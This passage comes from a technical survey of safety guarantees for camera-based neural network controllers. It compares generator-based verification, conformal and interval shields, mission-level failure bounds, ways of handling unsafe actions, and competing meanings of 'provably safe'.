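A limit on pixel changes covers small attacks on one image, but a safety proof for a whole journey must cover all the images a camera could take from each position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network. Its generator learns to turn a state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, into an image that a second network can't distinguish from a real one. The latent variables represent everything the state leaves out, such as skid marks or lighting.

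Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with few inputs. Katz and colleagues did this for an aircraft that follows a runway using greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. The combined network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two latent variables instead of 128 pixels. They divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the possible steering commands in each. They proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway, within 10 degrees of straight ahead, is near the centre line after 16 seconds, whichever images the generator produces within the chosen latent range. They had narrowed that range from ±1 to ±0.8 because values near the edge often produced images with visible faults.

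Interval arithmetic again gives loose bounds when the verifier calculates how the aircraft or car moves. Suppose a cell contains all distances from 10 to 12 m, and the controller brakes hard at 10 m and gently at 12 m. A verifier that computes the range of distances and the range of commands separately has to consider gentle braking at 10 m, which never happens. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) avoids this by adding the equations of motion to the network and joining several time steps into one larger network. On the runway task, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than the new method's. On an emergency braking task whose images had 24 times as many values, the older method couldn't prove any state safe.

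In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) returned to the braking task, in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning must stop a car before an obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and the controller also receives the exact speed. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they searched for a failure by simulation, then tried to prove that there was none. When the set of possible states grew too wide over a whole run, they computed it for only part of the run and showed that no collision could follow from there. This step completed the proof for more than half of the cells they proved safe with the greyscale generator.

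| Generator | Verifier | Proved safe | Failure found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

One failure is enough to mark a whole cell as unsafe, and some failures may start so close to the obstacle that no controller could have stopped in time. Nearly all the unresolved cells in the last row are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. They estimate that analysing the rest would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours, for images with about 3,000 values each. The 240 by 320 pixel colour image described at the beginning has 75 times as many values.

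Simpler networks are also easier to verify. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original distance network, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional one. In a trial of about 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the attention network.

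### Retraining a controller so that proofs succeed

All these generator-based proofs check a finished controller. A failed proof shows that something is wrong or that the bounds are too loose, but it doesn't change the controller. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) include the verifier's bounds in training, as Wu and colleagues did for small attacks.

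The method starts with a controller that already drives well and retrains it with two penalties. One keeps its commands close to those of the original. The other depends on how far the car could drift from the centre of its lane within K steps, for any image the generator can produce. This penalty is the sum of the verifier's left and right bounds divided by K − 1, so bounds of 0.4 m and 0.6 m over 11 steps give 0.1. Training begins with short runs and gradually increases K. It returns more often to the starting states with the widest bounds, which it keeps in a list.

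Retraining doesn't make every proof succeed, so Ma and colleagues use statistics to say how often one does. They draw N starting states at random and check each separately. A starting state passes if the verifier proves that the car stays in its lane for K steps whatever values the latent variables take, even if these change at every step. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the N states, a new starting state from the same source is safe with probability at least

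(share that pass) − √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2N)

The guarantee is statistical over starting states and worst-case over the generator's images, which is why it is called semi-probabilistic. Checking single starting states instead of whole cells makes each proof easier, but gives no certainty about the states in between.

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states but don't state δ. With δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is 3 percentage points. If 1,900 states pass, a new starting state is safe with probability at least 92%. Even if all 2,000 pass, the formula gives only 97%, while an exact binomial calculation would give 99.85%. The formula is therefore needlessly loose when nearly all proofs succeed.

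The experiments covered a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated car and a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. In each, the original controller had learned to imitate a hand-tuned one. Only the three comparison methods used reinforcement learning. One of them is abbreviated VSRL, like Hunt and colleagues' system, but is a different method. Over 100 runs of 200 steps, the retrained controllers stayed about as close to the centre of the lane as the reinforcement learning controllers. The retrained controllers had a considerably higher certified probability of staying in the lane in all three settings.

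The other controllers didn't necessarily leave the lane more often, because a controller can drive safely and still fail verification if its bounds are loose. Ma and colleagues trained theirs to have tight bounds. The images were also only 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale, even for the real car.

### Generated images and real ones

Ma and colleagues assume that, for every state and every condition in the surroundings, the generator can produce an image within some distance p of the real one. If the verifier allows for a change of up to p around each generated image, the proof also covers the real camera. But they don't give a value for p or report measuring it. For the miniature city they had only 400 labelled images, which they used to adapt a generator trained on simulated roads. No finite set of images could confirm an assumption about all conditions, and 400 is a small number even for testing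 it.

Katz and colleagues did measure the distance. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image their generator could produce, which let them state what share of the training images lay within any chosen distance. This revealed that one generator had learned to draw the runway only between the dashes of its centre line. However, the measurement covers only training images, and the safety proof doesn't use the distance.

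The latent variables in Akinwande and colleagues' generator represent physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a reader can tell which conditions the proof is meant to cover. On simulated colour images the generator had not seen, the typical pixel error was 0.118, compared with 0.191 for an older generator with 130 times as many parameters. A pixel limit would still have to be large to cover this error. Even if brightness runs from −1 to 1, the error is about 6% of the full scale, five times the largest change in Wu and colleagues' training. Some pixels must be off by at least that much, unless other latent values give a better match.

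Generated images may not need to match the real ones pixel for pixel, because only the controller's response matters for safety. Geng and colleagues trained their generator to produce images that lead to the same action as the real ones, and gave most weight to the pixels that affect that action. On a task where a car must climb a hill, this reduced the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018. In tests from 20 starting states, the car's path with generated images differed from its path with real images by 0.07% of the state range. On a braking task the difference was 4.45%.

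Their generator has no latent variables, so it produces exactly one image for each state. This is one reason their bounds were up to 69 times narrower than with an older kind of generator, but it also means the proof covers no variation in lighting or weather. A narrower bound is therefore not always better, because a generator can make verification easier by leaving out images that the camera would produce.

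The geometric method of Estornell and colleagues needs no learned generator, but it works only for scenes that can be split into separate objects. They say it would need further guarantees to carry over from simulation to the real world.

Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on how far the real system's path can stray from the one in the proof. This would be more useful than pixel distance, because a designer could add it directly to the safety margin. But it would hold only for conditions like those in the test runs, so the proof would again depend on representative data and would no longer protect against an attacker.

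## What each guarantee promises and what it costs

Each of these approaches comes with a theorem, but only some of the theorems limit accidents over a whole run. The table compares one system from each approach and adds the conformal shield by Scarbro and colleagues, which turns each image into a set of possible states and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. H is the number of steps in a run, and λ is the risk that the conformal shield tolerates for each action. In the last column, "yes" means the proof covers perception, action and motion together, and "partly" means it does so only if the designer supplies a correct ε.

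| System | Bound on perception | Effect on the action | Theorem about a whole run | Fails first if | RL agent | Real images | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSRL | Position error of each object; worst case, assumed | Monitor replaces unsafe actions | Every state is safe | the detector misses an object | Yes | No | Partly |
| Conformal shield | Set of possible states; conformal, per image | Permits actions safe in the whole set | Perfect perception only: failure at most 1 − (1 − λ)^H | the policy visits states that were rare in calibration | No | No | No |
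| Interval POMDP shield | Error rates in each state; confidence intervals | Permits actions with enough worst-case belief | Safe with probability at least (βγ)^H | the light changes the error rates | Yes | No | Yes |
| PWC | Largest error in a room; conformal, per room | Planner avoids enlarged boxes | Collisions in at most a share α of rooms | new rooms differ from the calibration rooms | No | Yes (depth camera) | Yes |
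| Segway barrier filter | Error of the state estimate; worst case, assumed | Filter limits each command | True state stays safe | the error exceeds ε | No | No | Partly |
| COPPOL | Average share of hazardous pixels missed; conformal | Penalty in the reward | None | new terrain differs from the calibration images | Yes | Yes (satellite) | No |
| UNISafe | Share of familiar predictions flagged; conformal, per run | Fallback policy takes over | Limits false alarms only | an unfamiliar prediction gets a low score | Yes | Yes | No |
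| Verified braking controller | Outputs for all generated images; worst case, computed | None; checks a finished controller | No collision from the verified starting cells | the camera delivers an image the generator can't | Yes | No | Yes (generated images) |

None of the eight systems combined reinforcement learning, real images and a safety proof for the full loop. The interval shield lacks only real images, because Scarbro and Mangal simulated the perception model's outputs. PWC has a real camera and a proof of the full loop, but it uses a conventional planner. UNISafe and COPPOL combine reinforcement learning with real images, but their theorems don't guarantee a limit on accidents. Ma and colleagues' verified controller drove a real miniature car, but it had learned by imitation, and the proof covered only generated images.

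One likely reason for the gap is that the full loop is easiest to verify when someone can list the possible situations in advance, such as 16 states on a taxiway or a fixed set of positions in a room. Reinforcement learning from images is most useful when that isn't possible.

### From one image to a mission

Most conformal guarantees apply to a single image. The simplest way to extend one to a mission is the union bound, which adds up the per-step miss rates. If each step has a miss rate of at most α, the chance of at least one miss over 100 steps is at most 100α. To keep this bound at 5%, α must be 0.05/100 = 0.0005.

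This determines how many labelled images the team needs. A finite conformal margin requires at least 1/α − 1 images, which is 1,999 here. With exactly 1,999, the margin equals the largest error among them, so a single wrong label can determine it. The wall robot takes 100 steps in only ten seconds. An hour has 36,000 steps and would require at least 719,999 images.

The margin grows as well. Suppose the robot's 90% margin is 0.15 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the 99.95% margin is about 0.32 m. If their sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common, it is about 0.50 m, and the robot would have to brake whenever its estimated distance is below 0.85 m instead of 0.50 m.

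For a perception model that chooses among discrete states, a smaller α produces larger sets of possible states. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated their conformal shield with 825 simulated camera images, 15% of their 5,500. By the same formula, 825 images could limit the chance of any miss to 5% for at most 41 steps. At their strictest setting, α = 0.005, the union bound on that chance is 15% over 30 steps. At their loosest, α = 0.05, it is 150%, which provides no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 100%.

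The union bound requires the miss rate at every step to be at most α, but it doesn't require misses to be independent. Independence would raise the permitted α only to about 0.000513 and save about 50 calibration images. Conformal prediction guarantees a miss rate of at most α at a given step only if the image at that step is exchangeable with the calibration images. The policy can break this condition by steering the robot towards difficult views. If the miss rate in front of a glass door is 2%, ten steps there add 20 percentage points to the total, which is four times the allowance.

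The true miss rate also depends on which images are drawn for calibration. With 1,999 independent images, it still has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.0005. Reducing that chance to δ = 0.05 requires 5,990 images if the margin is the largest calibration error.

Calibrating over whole runs, as PWC does over whole rooms, makes the addition unnecessary. With one score per run and α = 0.05, calibration needs at least 19 runs. At 100 steps each, those runs contain 1,900 images, so this needs only slightly less data, and the margin is still the largest error among them. With more runs, the method can give a smaller margin if large errors fall in the same runs, because a run with 30 large errors counts as only one bad run. The runs must be exchangeable, so a new policy requires new calibration unless, as in PWC, each score already covers every position the robot may visit.

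Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, also divide a total failure probability among the steps, though for systems that measure their state with noisy sensors instead of inferring it from images. They use equal shares for missions of fixed length and, for unlimited ones, shares that shrink fast enough for the infinite sum to stay within the total. With the sequence they suggest and a total of 5%, the hundredth step's allowed failure probability is only about 0.00005%. Conformal calibration would need almost two million images for that α.

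Goodall and Belardinelli can use such small probabilities because they calculate them from a formula, without having to observe such rare events. Their Gaussian process, a statistical model of the system's motion, predicts the next state as a bell curve that widens where data are scarce, and the formula gives the probability of the curve's far tails. The result is correct only if the tails have that shape, and the method approximates predictions several steps ahead as bell curves even when they are not.

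Multiplying probabilities step by step also weakens a guarantee quickly. Even with perfect perception and no stuck states, Scarbro and colleagues' theorem only bounds the chance of failure over H steps by 1 − (1 − λ)^H. At their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, this is 96% over 30 steps. A shield that looks further ahead may do better in a particular system, but the bound stays the same. Scarbro and Mangal warn that their own bound can become vacuous even when tests show high safety. A weak bound gives a designer little reason to trust a system outside the tests, though it doesn't mean the system is dangerous.

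### When caution is cheap and when it stops the agent

Caution reduces reward only slightly when the agent has a safe way to earn it. COPPOL's rovers could drive around the craters and still reached their goals in nearly every lunar episode. PWC reached the goal in 90 of 100 simulated rooms, most of which had space around the chairs. VSRL lost reward in only one of four tasks, and only about 2%, because staying safe was usually also how the agent earned reward.

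Caution leaves many more runs unfinished in narrow passages, or when the agent has no safe default action. The interval shield got stuck in about 80% of runs on the crowded Obstacle grid. The ensemble version of ATOM-CBF left the racing car deadlocked in two thirds of runs. With one policy, UNISafe left 28% of Jenga runs unfinished. In Scarbro and Mangal's comparison on the taxiway, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs at its safest setting but got stuck in 85.5%. The setting that finished the most runs safely finished only 25%, and nearly all of its other runs failed.

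Verification doesn't block any actions, so its drawbacks arise before the system is in use. Akinwande and colleagues chose a distance network with more than twice the average error of an alternative because it made the braking controller easier to verify.

Scarbro and colleagues explain that some earlier shields avoid stuck states by permitting any action that is nearly as safe as the safest one available. These shields can't limit accidents over a whole run, because in some states even the safest action is dangerous. Their own shield applies the same threshold λ in every state, which makes such a limit possible but sometimes leaves no permitted action.

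Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent could take another image, stop, or call a human operator. They also see a stuck state as an early warning and recommend measuring, before deployment, how often it occurs.

Goodall and Belardinelli require the designer to supply a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Before each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took the policy's action once and then followed the backup controller for N steps. It allows the action only if the system would very probably stay safe and return to the region. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately. A small N makes the shield reject more actions because the system has less time to return, while a large N takes longer to compute. The method avoids stuck states only where someone has already found a suitable controller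 and region, and finding them is hard for a robot among unfamiliar obstacles.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Blocking an action also affects what the agent learns. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle unsafe actions. Masking removes them before the agent chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action, either picked at random or supplied by a fail-safe controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice, as barrier filters do.

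Suppose a car can steer between −30 and 30 degrees, only angles from −10 to 10 are safe, and the policy picks angles uniformly from 6 to 18. Projection changes the unsafe two thirds of its choices to 10 degrees. Random replacement spreads them evenly between −10 and 10. Krasowski and colleagues' masking method for continuous actions divides every angle by three, which gives 2 to 6 degrees and changes even the choices that were already safe.

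With projection, the agent tries actions at the edge of the safe range far more often than those inside it. This often leaves it with fewer safe actions at the next step, and small rounding errors at the edge can leave the optimiser without a solution. Random replacement makes the agent explore more of the safe range, but the agent uses what it has learned less often. Masking suits agents with a few discrete actions because it doesn't change how they explore. For continuous actions, the method above works only if the safe range is a simple box with the same centre as the full range.

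Krasowski and colleagues benchmarked the three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods prevented every violation. On the quadrotor, the harder task, random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened much less often than the other two.

The result also depended on what the agent recorded after an intervention. Recording the safe action in place of the agent's own proposal helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement often produces actions the current policy would rarely choose, while some algorithms are designed to learn only from that policy's own actions. For both methods, recording the proposal with a fixed penalty brought the highest reward and the fewest interventions. On average, these agents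 outperformed agents with no safety restrictions.

Penalizing unsafe proposals doesn't always help. Fulton and colleagues' FOSSIL agents did worse with such a penalty. In the two benchmark tasks, the penalty probably helped because both tasks reward the agent for staying near a target, which also keeps it safe.

Other studies don't settle which method is best. In a study of energy management cited by Krasowski and colleagues, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that a fail-safe controller outperformed random replacement. Scarbro and Mangal tested random replacement on controllers that had finished training, so their results don't show how it affects learning. Goodall and Belardinelli largely avoid the problem by training the policy inside a learned model, where it can try unsafe actions without harm. The shielded agent gathers data in the real environment, so the shield influences the policy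 only through the data it lets the agent collect.

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues gave every agent the exact state. With a camera, the shield might allow an action in one image and block it in the next, although the robot has hardly moved. A penalty would then partly punish the agent for perception errors, and the agent might learn to avoid places where the camera performs badly. That could be useful, but could also make the agent needlessly cautious.

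### Removing the shield after training

Carr and colleagues used masking in their grid tasks and tested whether an agent could later do without its shield. They counted violations after training as well as during it, averaged over six tasks:

| Training method | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
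| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

An agent that trains with a shield never experiences the actions the shield blocks, so it has no reason to learn that they are bad. If the shield is suddenly removed, the agent has to learn this through accidents. Carr and colleagues faded the shield out by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero. The agent then tried a few forbidden actions, received low reward and learned to avoid them while the shield still blocked most of the rest.

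Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is too conservative and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. The trained network is also easier to analyse formally without the shield. But violations can still happen while the shield is gradually removed, so a team would want to do this in a simulator. The guarantee ends when the shield stops checking actions, and a camera-based policy then needs a new proof, such as one from network verification, to be guaranteed safe.

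### The dispute over the word "provable"

Krasowski and colleagues reserve "provably safe" for hard guarantees because probabilistic methods sometimes fail to detect an unsafe action. They consider this unacceptable where a failure would be disastrous, as in autonomous driving, power grids or robots working beside people. They recommend probabilistic methods when nobody can bound the measurement errors and disturbances. For a system that relies on perception, they require someone to verify that the perception module stays within its error bounds.

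The survey doesn't apply this standard strictly. Its list of provably safe methods includes VSRL, although nobody verified VSRL's detector. It also includes methods tested with unbounded disturbances, on the grounds that they would be provably safe if the disturbances were bounded. Hard guarantees are therefore often conditional too.

Goodall and Belardinelli use "provably safe" for both hard and probabilistic guarantees. They argue that sensor noise, disturbances and limited data make some uncertainty unavoidable. In their model, sensor noise follows a bell curve and can be arbitrarily large, so no finite margin can cover every possible error. They can still prove a lower limit on the probability that the system stays safe, and the designer can set that limit as close to one as the task requires.

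In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) use "safety" for the strict promise that a system never breaks its constraints, and call their own guarantee "runtime assurance". They argue that the strict promise is often impossible to keep when the equations of motion are unknown and conditions keep changing, so they instead limit how often the system breaks its constraints in the long run, and how severely.

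Their method changes the adaptive rule that Huriot and colleagues used to adjust a latent safety filter. That rule treats a near miss and a serious crash alike. Wu and colleagues replace the miss indicator eₜ with

eₜ(1 + wcₜ)

where cₜ is the cost of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is a weight that the designer chooses. With α = 0.2, η = 0.05 and w = 5, a harmless miss lowers the working miss rate αₜ by 0.04, as before. A miss that causes a violation with a cost of 0.6 lowers it by 0.19, so the controller becomes cautious much faster. The rule keeps the long-run average of this weighted loss at or below α. If the controller can always satisfy its tightened constraint, the average cost is therefore at most α/w, or 0.04 in this example. But the rule becomes more cautious only after a miss, and that miss may already be a crash.

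For camera-based systems, the strict definition has the drawback of putting VSRL, which assumes its ε, in a higher class than PWC, whose 15% limit on collisions comes from measurements in 400 simulated rooms. A more useful test is whether the theorem limits accidents over a whole run and relies on a perception bound that someone has established. PWC and the interval shield come closest to meeting this test, within the conditions of their calibration data. COPPOL and UNISafe do not meet it, because their theorems limit missed pixels and false alarms, and an agent can crash while both stay within their limits.
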